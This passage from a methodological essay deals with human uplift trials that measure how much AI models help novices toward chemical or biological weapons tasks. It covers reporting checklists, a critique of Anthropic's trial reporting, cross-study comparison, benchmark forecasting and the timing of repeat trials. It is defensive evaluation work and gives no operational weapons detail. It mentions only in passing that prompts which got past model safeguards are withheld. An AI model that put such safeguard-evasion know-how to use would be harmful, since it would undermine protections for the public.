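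A safety claim that uplift is below the limit on every task needs no correction for multiple tests. The claim is wrong only if uplift reaches the limit on at least one task, and the test for that task already has at most a 5% chance of missing it. Adding tests does, however, make a harmless model more likely to fail at least one. If it has a 95% chance of passing each of five independent tests, it has only a 77% chance of passing them all. A company that wants a good chance of clearing such a model needs more participants, and should not be allowed to drop a task the model failed.

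## Reporting the results

Outsiders know an uplift study only through its report, so the report has to give them enough detail to disagree with its conclusions. They can object to a dropped task, for example, only if the report mentions it. The report should contain at least the twelve items below. A team that kept good records during the study can cover most of them in a few pages.

| Item | What to report | What readers cannot judge without it |
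|---|---|---|
| Population and recruitment | Who could take part, where the team found them, and their skill in the subject and with AI | Whose performance the result describes |
| Task | What the task stands in for, how the team chose it, and whether specialists helped | Whether success has any bearing on real harm |
| Participant flow | How many people the team screened, enrolled, assigned to each arm and analysed, and why others left | Whether dropout created or hid a difference |
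| Control condition | The tools allowed, the tools blocked, and any known use of AI | What the uplift is relative to |
| Model and safeguards | The version, how it differs from the released model, its tools, any updates, and which safeguards were on | Which system the result applies to |
| Time allowed | Hours of work, and the period over which they were spread | Whether people lacked the ability or ran out of time |
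| Incentives | Pay and bonuses in each arm | Whether participants had reason to try as hard as an attacker |
| Scoring | The pass mark or rubric, who scored, whether they knew the arm, and how often they agreed | What "success" means, and whether scorers favoured one arm |
| Counts per arm | Successes out of the number assigned, or the average score and its standard deviation | Whether the calculations are right |
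| Effect and interval | The difference and the ratio, each with a confidence interval | How large an effect the study could have missed |
| Deviations | Every change to the registered plan, with its date, the reason and, where possible, the result under the original rule | Whether the team changed the study to suit the result |
| Funding and conflicts | Money, free access to models, and who controlled the design, analysis and publication | Who could have influenced the conclusions |

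Other people's summaries can lose details even when the report covers every item. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, describes the 153 people in the Active Site trial as undergraduates, although about 29 of them were not. The most important details therefore belong at the top. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends naming the design, population, AI tool and comparison condition in the title.

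McCaslin and colleagues warn that a company can make a model look less dangerous by reporting only tests with the safeguards on. Company support for a study is also easy to under-report, because it may not involve money. Kelly and colleagues ask researchers to declare free access to models and to flag any support from a company whose product they are testing.

### What CONSORT, CONSORT-AI and STREAM require

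CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) is the usual checklist for reporting randomized trials in medicine. The current version is *CONSORT 2025 editable checklist* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025). Authors have to describe how they recruited and randomized participants, account for everyone in a flow diagram, and give each arm's results with an effect size and its precision. They also have to report whether participants received the treatment as intended, which in an uplift study means whether people in the AI arm used the model. The *CONSORT 2025 statement* (2025) keeps the older requirements to identify the study as a randomized trial and provide a structured summary. Authors now also have to explain where others can get the anonymized data and statistical code.

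CONSORT-AI is a 2020 extension for medical trials of AI systems. According to Kelly and colleagues, it adds 14 items, including the version of the algorithm, updates to it and how people interacted with it. They recommend publishing a completed CONSORT-AI checklist with the results of an uplift study. Like SPIRIT-AI, the extension assumes a medical setting, so a team still has to describe contamination, safeguards and unannounced model changes separately.

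STREAM has 28 criteria for judging whether a report is detailed enough for independent scrutiny. They cover the test's relevance to a threat, how the test was built and scored, the effort made to get the model's best performance, the model's results, the comparison with humans, and the interpretation of the results. A reader gives the report one point, half a point or none on each criterion. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report detailed enough only if it fully satisfies all 28.

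STREAM's criteria on interpretation are useful for uplift studies because CONSORT has little like them. A drug company reports a trial and a regulator decides whether to approve the drug, whereas an AI company often both runs the trial and makes the release decision. Under STREAM, the company states which results would have changed its conclusion and whether it registered them in advance. It also reports how long its staff had to consider the results before release, what performance it expects in the near future, and any notable disagreements about what the results meant. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate such disagreements with an invented report in which three of eight safety staff dissent. In it, the company gives the dissenters' reasons, the two-to-one vote of an outside panel, and the changes it made in response.

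Kelly and colleagues write that STREAM explicitly excludes randomized studies with human participants. The exclusion applies only to its 28 scored criteria, and an unscored appendix gives advice on reporting these studies. A company can follow that advice, but it cannot truthfully claim that an uplift study has met the STREAM standard.

The appendix is still worth following. Under it, researchers should explain how they chose the task and the measurements, what they meant by "novice", and what the study had enough participants to show. They should also describe what they did to prevent cheating, any notable cases of it, any training participants received in using AI, the models and extra tools participants had, and the safeguards in place.

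No later version of STREAM appears to have extended the scoring to uplift studies, and the newer standards cover neighbouring subjects:

- NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) comes from an international network whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. It covers automated tests and places human uplift studies outside its scope. For those, it refers readers to preliminary suggestions that RAND published in 2025, and it leaves open the possibility of covering them later.
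- *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (2026) is a consensus checklist for behavioural research that uses language models. An uplift study is a behavioural experiment, so the checklist may help, but it was not designed for decisions about dangerous capabilities.
- *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* offers a checklist for studies that compare a model's score with human scores. Its authors used it to review 115 such comparisons. It could help a team describe its control arm, but it does not cover people working with AI.

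For now, a team can use CONSORT and CONSORT-AI to report the trial and borrow STREAM's criteria on interpretation to explain the decision.

### Stating the claim

Kelly and colleagues provide a template for stating what a trial found. Slightly simplified, it reads:

*In [population and task], assignment to [AI access] changed [outcome] by [effect and interval], compared with [control condition], over [period]. Applying this to [other people, tasks or models] requires more evidence.*

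The word "assignment" matters because some people in the AI arm may never use the model. Kelly and colleagues suggest that a claim outside the template usually goes further than the study allows. Two loosely worded headlines about studies described earlier show what the template adds.

**Loose:** AI makes novices four times as accurate at biology.

Being assigned a choice of several 2025 AI models, rather than internet access without AI, raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to just over 17% (odds ratio 4.16, 95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The study included 57 novices, and time limits ranged from 90 minutes to 13 hours per task. Applying this result to laboratory work or newer models requires more evidence.

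The loose version presents an odds ratio as a ratio of accuracies. It also omits that accuracy was low to begin with and that, even with AI, the novices got more than 80% of answers wrong.

**Loose:** AI does not help novices in the laboratory.

In an eight-week study, 153 novices attempted three core laboratory tasks that model virus production. Some were assigned to use mid-2025 AI models without safety classifiers, and the rest had internet access without AI. The share who completed all three tasks was 1.4 percentage points lower in the AI group (95% confidence interval −9.9 to 6.9, AI group minus comparison group). Applying this result to skilled AI users or newer models requires more evidence.

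Many readers will see the −1.4 and ignore the interval, so a null result also needs a sentence in plain words. Here it could be "The trial rules out a rise of 10 points but not a rise of 5." That is more useful to a decision-maker than "no significant difference", and a journalist can quote it without explaining confidence intervals.

### Withholding hazardous details

Some details of an uplift study could help an attacker, so a team has good reason to withhold the exact task, the materials, the methods of participants who succeeded, their conversations with the model and any prompts that got past its safeguards. The team may also need to withhold which of the model's answers enabled participants to complete the hardest step.

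Most of the minimum report carries no such risk. Publishing that 12 of 40 people succeeded does not reveal how they did it, and neither does publishing the size of the arms, the hours allowed, the pay, the control condition, the dropout or the confidence interval. Without the counts, the interval and the control condition, readers cannot check the company's claim that uplift was high or low.

The task and the pass mark are harder to handle because readers need to know how demanding they were. A team can replace the details with a general description that gives the number of steps, whether the work was on paper or in a laboratory, how realistic specialists thought it was, and how often trained people succeed under the same conditions, to show that the task was possible.

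Publishing a result may occasionally be hazardous, because news of a large uplift could draw attention to a model or a method. A company that withholds a result for this reason should not publicly cite the study as evidence that the model is safe, and it should still give the result to a government institute. Otherwise, companies could publish reassuring studies and keep alarming ones to themselves. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners, three were not expected to be published, for proprietary or security reasons.

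McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving an independent third party, such as an AI security institute, any details that must stay secret, and printing that party's statement in the report. They justify outside scrutiny partly by citing cases from other industries, such as that of Merck, which they say obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years.

A statement that an institute "reviewed the study" is of little use. It should at least answer these questions:

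- Did the reviewers see the full task, the registered plan and the individual results, or only a summary?
- Did they recalculate the main result from the raw data?
- Did the task and the outcome match the plan?
- Do they agree that the withheld details are hazardous, and do any of those details weaken the conclusion?
- Who paid the reviewers, and could the company change their statement?

Reviewers can answer all of these questions without revealing anything about the task. If a team locked the task details in an appendix when it registered the study, the reviewers can start with that appendix.

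### How Anthropic reported the Claude Mythos 5 trials

AI companies usually publish their safety tests in a system card, a long report that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, published in June, describes two exercises that the company calls uplift trials. The two models have the same weights, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards and is available to the public.

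The trials contributed to Anthropic's decision about whether Mythos 5 had reached two thresholds, which it explains in the summary of its September 2026 card for the next version, Mythos 5.1. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and said the CB-2 judgment was much less clear than for earlier models.

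In the chemical trial, seven chemists with PhDs used the model and three had only the internet. The table scores Anthropic's description of the trial's methods and results against the minimum report, on STREAM's scale of one, a half or zero.

| Item | What Anthropic reports | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Population and recruitment | Chemists with PhDs, later called "non-expert"; nothing on recruitment or skill with AI | ½ |
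| Task | A planning exercise on new chemical agents; no account of how the company designed it | ½ |
| Participant flow | Seven people with the model and three without; nothing on how they were assigned or whether any left | ½ |
| Control condition | Internet only; nothing on how the company kept AI out | ½ |
| Model and safeguards | An earlier version with safeguards removed, which Anthropic expected to resemble the final one; no tools listed for this trial | ½ |
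| Time allowed | Nothing | 0 |
| Incentives | Nothing | 0 |
| Scoring | A shared rubric and independent outside graders; nothing on blinding or agreement | ½ |
| Counts or scores per arm | Nothing | 0 |
| Effect and interval | "Moderate" and "significant" uplift, with no figures | 0 |
| Deviations | No mention of a registered plan or changes to it | 0 |
| Funding and conflicts | Clear that Anthropic tested its own model; nothing on who paid the graders | ½ |

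The total is 3.5 out of 12. Another reader might award some of the half-points differently, but the five zeros are hard to dispute. Secrecy does not explain them, because Anthropic could have published ten rubric scores, the time limit and the pay without revealing any chemistry. Hong and colleagues' paper on the Active Site trial covers nearly all twelve items. Its clearest omission is the virus result under the original pass mark.

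The missing scores matter because Anthropic writes that the model gave "significant uplift" over the control group. If "significant" means statistically significant, the two groups' scores must have barely overlapped. Ten people can be divided into groups of seven and three in 120 ways, so even if all seven model users had outscored all three controls, the one-sided p-value would be 1/120, or 0.008. In a standard rank test without ties, it would fall below 0.05 only if the model user scored higher in at least 19 of the 21 possible pairings of a model user with a control. If "significant" only means "substantial", readers need to know how large the difference was and how much the scores varied.

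"Non-expert" is also a confusing description of people with chemistry PhDs. Anthropic may mean that they had no weapons expertise. A reader who takes the term literally would conclude that the model helps people with no scientific training, which this trial did not test.

The biological trial had five teams, each with a PhD biologist, an operations specialist and an experienced user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most steps, but this was their own impression. Anthropic describes no teams working without the model, so the exercise as described does not measure uplift by comparing conditions. The most informative result is that every plan still had critical gaps after reviewers tested it.

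Anthropic took its strongest evidence about CB-2 from a third exercise, in which six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three non-specialist pairs beat all the specialist pairs on both quality and feasibility, and Anthropic suggests that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. If all six pairs were equally good, non-specialist pairs would take the top two places in a single ranking one time in five, so the result is compatible with that reading. But every pair had the model, so the exercise cannot show how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it.

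Outside graders estimated that the same plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. The study used this estimate in place of a control arm, but the estimate could be far off. A few pairs working for 16 hours without the model would have provided a real comparison, and because the agricultural task was harmless, there would have been little reason to keep their scores secret.

Anthropic reported other parts of its testing much more fully, and it should report the human trials the same way. For an automated test of designing RNA sequences, it gives the number of people in the human comparison (57), their time limit (two to three hours), the number of attempts by each model (eight) and the scores it would consider notable. It also explains why it added new measures and keeps the old ones for judging those thresholds. A dated list at the front of the card records corrections made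 after publication.

The card's qualitative findings are useful even without figures. Chemists found arithmetic errors, overoptimistic plans and invented quantities that the model presented as confidently as sourced ones. These findings suggest where a less expert user might go wrong and give designers of a larger trial specific failures to measure.

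## Comparing results across laboratories and model versions

Published uplift ratios for the same AI model often disagree. Vaccaro and colleagues list uplift ratios (U) of 2.1, 1.5 and 1.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from three Anthropic studies, and of 2.5 and 1.82 for Claude Opus 4. Someone who compared the 2.1 for 3.7 Sonnet with the 1.82 for Opus 4 would conclude that the newer model helps people less.

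The table gives their nine public evaluations, followed by two studies published in 2026.

| Study | Task | Participants | U | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Plan how to acquire a biological weapon | Not given | 2.1 | Yes |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 models | The same planning task | Groups of 8–10 | 2.5 (Opus 4), 1.7 (Sonnet 4), 1.5 (3.7 Sonnet) | Opus 4 only |
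| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 | Reconstruct a virus | Not given | 1.97 (Opus 4.5), 1.82 (Opus 4), 1.32 (3.7 Sonnet) | Not given |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Answer questions relevant to weapons risk | 30 | Not published | No |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Acquire an infectious virus | 24 | Not published | No |
| RAND | Plan a biological attack | 15 teams | 0.94 | No |
| OpenAI | Research tasks for biological threats | 100 | 1.15 | No |
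| Meta | Plan a chemical or biological attack | Not given | Not published | No |
| Meta | Complete a cybersecurity challenge | 62 | Not published | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Computer-based biology questions | 57 | 4.16 (probably an odds ratio) | Yes |
| Hong and colleagues | Core laboratory tasks | 153 | 0.79 | No |

The RAND, OpenAI and Meta studies are now mainly of historical interest, because they tested models several generations old. RAND's teams wrote slightly less viable plans with AI than without it, and OpenAI's participants did about 15% better with it. Only OpenAI's evaluation, of the nine, has public data.

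Few companies run such trials. *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of the non-profit Future of Life Institute's comparison of seven AI companies, lists a trial only for Anthropic. It omits earlier studies by OpenAI and Meta, so it presumably counts only trials of recent models.

Even matching ratios can mislead. *Section 2*, a set of outside notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, describes a virology trial in which average scores ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for "agentic Mythos Preview". The ratio of these scores is 2.5, the same as for Opus 4 on the planning task. But "agentic" may mean that the model worked alone, in which case the ratio would not measure uplift.

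### Why Anthropic's figures differ

The system cards explain much of the disagreement. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic gave participants 12 hours over two days to draft a plan. Outside participants averaged 24% without the model and 50% with it, and Anthropic's own staff averaged 27% and 57%. In both groups, the average with the model was about 2.1 times the average without it.

The figure of 1.5 appears to come from the same round of testing. In the card for its Claude 4 models, Anthropic reports an uplift of 1.53 for 3.7 Sonnet under an updated rubric from Deloitte, the consultancy that graded the plans. If Deloitte regraded the same plans, the new rubric cut the measured gain by about half.

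The 1.32 ratio comes from a different task than the planning trials. Anthropic calls it an "ASL-4 virology uplift trial" in the contents of its Claude Opus 4.5 card. ASL-4 is a level on Anthropic's safety scale, which the company linked to help for state weapons programmes in its Claude 4 card. The planning trials concerned ASL-3, which covers help for people with basic technical training, so there is no reason to expect the same ratio on both tasks. Opus 4 did come out ahead of 3.7 Sonnet on both, so the order of the models is more consistent than the size of the ratios.

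The control conditions may also have differed. Anthropic describes the planning controls as having "basic internet resources", but does not say whether these included the AI summaries that search engines now show.

Chance could account for the rest. In the Claude 4 trial, controls scored 25% ± 13% and people with Opus 4 scored 63% ± 13%. Anthropic doesn't say next to these scores what the ± figures mean. If they are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4's ratio runs from roughly 1.7 to 4, which includes 1.82. If they are standard errors, the interval is wider.

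Vaccaro and colleagues put the ratios for Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and 3.7 Sonnet in one row, but the 3.7 Sonnet participants took part in the earlier round, so dividing 2.5 by 1.5 doesn't give a clean comparison of Opus 4 with 3.7 Sonnet. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 seem to share a control group, so their scores of 63% and 42% are easier to compare. However, Anthropic notes that it used an earlier and probably weaker snapshot of Sonnet 4, which may exaggerate the gap.

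The baseline also affects Anthropic's thresholds. The company judged that an uplift ratio of at least 5 would add significant risk and that 2.8 or less would be acceptable. With controls at 25%, even a perfect score gives a ratio of only 4, so no model could have reached the upper threshold. Anthropic also set an alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. This probably means an average score of 80%, which a model could reach and which Anthropic had registered for 3.7 Sonnet.

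### Comparing models in one trial

The fairest way to compare two models is to test them in the same trial, using a reference-model arm, in which participants work with an earlier model. The team should:

1. Recruit everyone from one pool, under the same rules, and give them the same training in using AI.
2. Randomize them during the same weeks to no AI, the earlier model or the new model.
3. Give every arm the same tasks, time and pay, and give both AI arms the same interface and tools, with the models' names hidden.
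4. Mix the work from all arms before scoring it with one rubric.
5. Register the difference between the two models as an outcome, with its own sample-size calculation.

An independent organisation can compare companies' models by giving each one its own trial arm. Active Site let participants switch between three companies' models, so its results cannot be used to rank the models.

A little algebra shows why one trial is better than two. Let C, A and B be the average results for the control arm, the earlier model and the new model. The uplift is A − C for the earlier model and B − C for the new one. Subtracting the first from the second gives:

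(B − C) − (A − C) = B − A

The control result cancels, along with any luck in who joined that arm. It also cancels in ratios, because (B/C) ÷ (A/C) = B/A.

If the models were in separate trials, with control results C₁ and C₂, the same subtraction gives:

(B − C₂) − (A − C₁) = (B − A) − (C₂ − C₁)

The last term remains. It contains chance variation in both control arms and any real difference between them, such as better search tools in the second trial.

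The extra term also makes the estimate less precise. Suppose each arm has n people and individual results have variance σ², so each arm's average has variance σ²/n. The estimated difference between the models has variance 2σ²/n in one trial and 4σ²/n across two. To match the precision of one trial with n people per arm, two trials would need 2n people in each of their four arms, or 8n in total. A single trial with three arms needs only 3n and still measures both models' uplift over no AI.

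For example, suppose the observed success rate is 10% without AI, 20% with the earlier model and 30% with the new one, and each arm has 200 people. If these rates come from a single trial, the new model's advantage over the earlier one is 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 18.4. If they come from two separate trials, each with its own no-AI arm, the interval runs from −0.3 to 20.3, which includes zero.

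Now suppose better search tools raise the second trial's control rate to 15%, while the new model's rate stays at 30%. The measured uplift is 10 points for the earlier model and 15 for the new one, so the new model's 10-point advantage shrinks to 5. The advantage disappears entirely when uplift is measured as a ratio, because U is 2 for both models.

Subtracting each trial's control score from its AI score is still useful when only separate trials exist. If the second trial recruited more capable people who scored 5 points higher in every arm, comparing the two AI arms directly would wrongly attribute those 5 points to the new model. Subtracting the control scores removes them, but only because the difference affected every arm equally.

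A reference-model arm has to be large, because the difference between two models is usually smaller than the difference between a model and no AI. With the same success rates, an alpha of 0.05 and 80% power, a trial needs 59 people per arm to detect the new model's uplift over no AI and 291 per arm to detect its advantage over the earlier model. A trial with 59 people per arm could find uplift but could not show that the new model was no worse than the old one.

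METR puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million and notes that most of it was fixed, so adding another model for existing participants is straightforward. A separate arm costs more because it needs more people, but it is still far cheaper than a second trial. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, another 77 participants would have added at most about $240,000 in pay, plus supplies and supervision.

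### Sharing tasks and control conditions

Laboratories that cannot run one trial together can at least use the same tasks and control condition. Paskov and colleagues list shared task libraries as a response to three of the nine problems that practitioners raised, and agreed-upon control conditions as a response to four.

A shared task library removes one large source of disagreement, but its tasks become less useful over time because developers may train models on them, deliberately or not, and participants may find the answers online. An institute could keep the library private and replace some tasks each year. It should retain a few old tasks to check whether the new ones are equally hard. If people using the same older model score 20% on the old tasks and 14% on the new ones, the new tasks are probably harder. In that case, a lower score for the latest model on the new tasks would not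 show that it is safer.

"Internet access" also needs a common definition. Active Site used firewalls to block AI tools, whereas Zhang and colleagues asked control participants to avoid them. A standard control bundle would specify the permitted sites and software, the blocked AI features, the working hours, the pay and any documents supplied. It should have a version number and a date, so that a laboratory that changes the bundle has to report a different version.

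These measures reduce the systematic part of C₂ − C₁ but not the part due to chance. Two trials with identical tasks and controls still give a less precise comparison than one trial that includes both models.

### Combining studies in a meta-analysis

A meta-analysis combines the results of several studies, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. It works well when the studies address nearly the same question. Suppose three trials each compare the same two models on the same tasks, and each estimates the difference with a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. Combining them narrows the margin to about 9 points.

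The existing studies are too different to combine into one estimate. The simplest method, which assumes one true effect, would combine the computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues with the core Active Site result to give an odds ratio of 3.5 (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 5.4). Zhang and colleagues' study would receive almost 90% of the weight because its interval is narrower. The combined estimate would describe neither answering questions at a screen nor completing laboratory work, even though it looks precise.

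A random-effects analysis allows the true effect to vary between studies. For the same two results, it gives an odds ratio of 2.0 with an interval from about 0.4 to 10. This interval reflects the uncertainty better, but it is too wide to be of much use to anyone making a decision. Two studies are also too few to estimate how much the true effect varies.

Selective reporting is another problem. The four evaluations for which Vaccaro and colleagues found no published effect sizes all had non-significant results. An average of the available ratios would leave them out and probably overstate the uplift. If companies withheld alarming results, the average could understate it.

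Meta-analysis will be more useful if laboratories agree on tasks and reference models in advance. Each trial could then contribute a direct comparison between the new and old models, in which the control group's results cancel out. Analysts should not treat two models compared with the same control group as independent studies, because a control group that scores unusually high or low by chance shifts both estimates.

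### Predicting uplift from benchmark scores

A benchmark takes hours or days to run, whereas a human trial can take months. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore propose predicting uplift from benchmark scores with a regression:

U ≈ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

Each BM is a model's score on one benchmark, and each β is the change in uplift associated with a one-point change in that score. A company would estimate the β values from past trials and use them to forecast the uplift of a minor new version. It would run human trials only as spot checks and on models with high forecast uplift. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest different benchmarks for different harms, such as tests of biology and instruction-following for biological risk. They present the idea as a first step and do not fit the regression to data.

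There is very little data to fit. Their table contains nine ratios from five studies, and no more than three of the ratios share a task and a rubric. For the planning task, those three are Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic's Claude 4 card also gives all three models' scores on two other tests:

| Model | U on the planning task | Creative biology score | Weapons questions answered better than experts |
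|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.53 | 0.45 | 17 of 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.70 | 0.37 | 17 of 33 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.53 | 0.41 | 18 of 33 |

In separate straight-line fits, predicted uplift rises by about 0.10 for each 0.01 gain in the creative biology score and falls by about 0.6 for each extra weapons question answered correctly. The two benchmarks therefore give opposite forecasts for a model that improves on both.

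Neither line is reliable. For a new model scoring 0.50 on creative biology, the forecast U is 2.9, with a 95% prediction interval from about −9 to 15. An equation with both benchmarks and a constant term would fit all three results perfectly, whatever they were.

Other tests may better predict the results of uplift trials. Anthropic uses the biosecurity organisation SecureBio's creative biology questions to assess a different threat, and it considers the scoring of the weapons questions unreliable. In longer virology tests, where the model used tools to complete several steps, the three models ranked in the same order as in the uplift trial.

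However, those scores were not stable between cards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.7% on one such test in its own card. In the next card, Anthropic reports that Sonnet 4 improved on 3.7 Sonnet in two tests, scoring 55% and 63.5%, so the older model must have scored lower than that, presumably because the tests or the scoring had changed. To use such a benchmark in a regression, a laboratory would have to rerun every old model under the current settings.

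Benchmark saturation is another problem. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that models quickly approached perfect scores on most public multiple-choice benchmarks in this field. Suppose one model scores 60% on a benchmark and has a U of 1.5, and the next scores 90% and has a U of 2.5. A line fitted to these two results gives a U of only 2.8 at a perfect score. A company that planned to run a human trial when the forecast U reached 5 would never run one, however much its models improved.

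A benchmark can stop providing reassurance about safety long before scores reach this ceiling. Anthropic called a virology test saturated because even 3.7 Sonnet had beaten the experts' average of 22.1%. According to *Section 2*, Claude Opus 4.6 later scored 48.3% and Mythos Preview 57.4%. Whether a model passes that test is no longer very informative about safety, but the scores still distinguish models and could help predict uplift.

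The forecast is least reliable for models much stronger than those already tested, which are also the most concerning. Uplift may jump when a model first solves a step that used to stop people. For example, a model that reliably produced correct DNA sequences, which Active Site's participants often could not get, might increase completion far more than earlier improvements did. A line fitted to results from the earlier models would not predict that increase.

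Results also differ between computer-based and laboratory tasks. Models of about the same generation were available in both 2026 studies, yet Zhang and colleagues report a 4.16-fold gain (probably an odds ratio) in accuracy on computer-based questions, while Hong and colleagues found no significant gain in completed laboratory work. Similar benchmark scores would therefore have to predict very different uplift depending on the task. A separate regression for laboratory work is not yet possible because the only large trial tested a mixture of models.

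For now, I would use high benchmark forecasts to choose which models to test on people. I would not use low forecasts to clear a model, because they are a weak reason to skip a trial. Teams can test the method by registering a forecast before each trial and comparing it with the result. If researchers ran two trials a year with three models in each, collecting 20 comparable results would take more than three years.

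### When the comparison point moves

Uplift can stay flat while people become much more capable. In the invented example below, each year's new model becomes freely available the following year, so that year's control arm can use it.

| Year | Success with no AI | Success with current free tools | Success with the new model | Uplift over free tools | Uplift over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 15% | 10 points | 10 points |
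| 2 | 5% | 15% | 25% | 10 points | 20 points |
| 3 | 5% | 25% | 35% | 10 points | 30 points |

Measured against current free tools, each release adds the same 10 points, and U falls from 3 to 1.4. Yet the share of novices who can complete the task has risen from 15% to 35%. The constant 10-point gain correctly describes what each release adds for someone who can already use the free tools, but it is not evidence that the overall danger has stopped growing.

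Anthropic has described its comparison in two ways that now lead to different results. In the cards for 3.7 Sonnet and the Claude 4 models, it measures success against a fixed baseline, "tools available in 2023". In an account of its Frontier Red Team's work, it compares AI with the most easily accessible alternative, which it takes to be the internet. These comparisons were once similar, but the easiest alternative for many people now includes a free AI chatbot. A control arm that uses the internet as it exists at the time of the study differs from one limited to 2023 tools.

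Rising AI literacy also affects the results. If people learn to ask better questions and check the answers, the AI arm improves even with the same model. If the control arm can use free AI tools, it improves as well, and the difference between the arms may hardly change.

Laboratories should include a fixed reference in any comparison with current tools. This can be a no-AI arm with a standard control bundle, or an old open-weight model with its weights and settings saved so that no provider can withdraw or update it. It is worth including both when the budget allows.

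Including both a no-AI group and an old-model group also helps to separate improvements in models from improvements in users' skill. Suppose people succeed 10% of the time with no AI and 20% with the old model. Two years later, a trial with similar recruits finds that 10% succeed with no AI and 28% with the old model. The old model hasn't changed, so the extra 8 points probably come from greater skill in using AI. If 40% succeed with a new model in the second trial, the 12-point difference between the two models is the new model's advantage for people with today's skills.

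Neither reference is perfectly fixed. Web pages change, and some now contain text written by AI. People who have used AI for years may also work differently without it. The no-AI arm will become harder to fill as more people refuse to give up AI, and eventually the old model may be the only practical reference. If researchers run both arms together while they still can, later researchers could estimate how much better participants did with the old model than with no AI. They would be combining separate trials, so the estimate would have the extra uncertainty described above.

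### When a new version needs a new trial

Companies release models much faster than researchers can run laboratory trials. METR reports that four frontier models appeared while the Active Site trial was running, and that companies usually plan to release a model only days or a few weeks after they finish training it. Setting up and running the trial took four people more than a year. The last session was on 22 August 2025, and Hong and colleagues' paper is dated 18 February 2026.

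METR therefore proposes running in-depth trials on their own schedule, perhaps twice a year at first. Companies would still run benchmarks on every release, and the trials would check whether the benchmarks remained a good guide. METR also notes that benchmarks are not always cheaper than trials. It estimates that the virology test cost $0.4 million to create and LAB-Bench $2.9 million, and models often beat the experts on such tests within months.

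Starting a new trial every six months would still leave a long delay. Active Site's results became public almost eight months after its trial began. If each trial's results took that long to publish, the newest models with published results would always be about eight to 14 months old. Giving companies and government institutes the main result as soon as the analysis is complete would shorten the delay, even if the full paper took longer.

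METR's proposal depends on the company being able to reverse a release. If a later trial finds high uplift, a company can add safeguards to a model on its own servers, but not to an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The trial should therefore come before release for open-weight models, and for any model when even a few months of higher risk would be unacceptable.

For other models, a new trial is most worthwhile in these cases:

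- The model can now do something that stopped participants in the last trial. For Active Site's tasks, a model that reliably designed correct DNA sequences would be a strong reason to repeat the trial.
- It gives a new kind of help, such as watching laboratory work through a camera or completing a long computer task without supervision.
- Its safeguards are weaker, or people have found an easy way around them.
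- Users have become much better at working with AI since the last trial, even if the model has barely changed.
- Several small upgrades have accumulated. Five successive gains of 10% add up to 61%, so the comparison should be with the last model that went through a human trial, not with the previous release.

A faster or cheaper version of a model with no new abilities usually does not need its own trial. In July 2026, Anthropic described Claude Opus 5 as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already assessed. That is a reasonable starting point for relying on earlier evidence, but a model can be weaker overall and still stronger on the step that matters, as the conflicting rankings of Anthropic's earlier models suggest. The company should test the new model on the steps that limited people in previous trials before it relies on the overall comparison. The earlier evidence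 also has to be good enough to reuse, and outsiders can't rely much on a human trial with no published scores.

METR also raises the possibility of a continuous trial, which keeps recruiting participants and adds models as they appear. If 20 people joined each arm every month, recruiting 77 people for an arm would take about four months, plus the time they need to finish the tasks. The team should compare participants using a new model only with those randomized to the control and reference arms during the same months. Reusing older controls would save money but bring back the differences between separate trials.

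METR notes that recent classifiers for chemical and biological risks probably took teams of engineers months to build. A company that waits until a trial finds dangerous uplift before it starts building such safeguards may have to delay a release or leave a model available without adequate protection. It can instead start when benchmarks or a small trial first raise concern, and use the larger trial to decide whether to turn the safeguards on.
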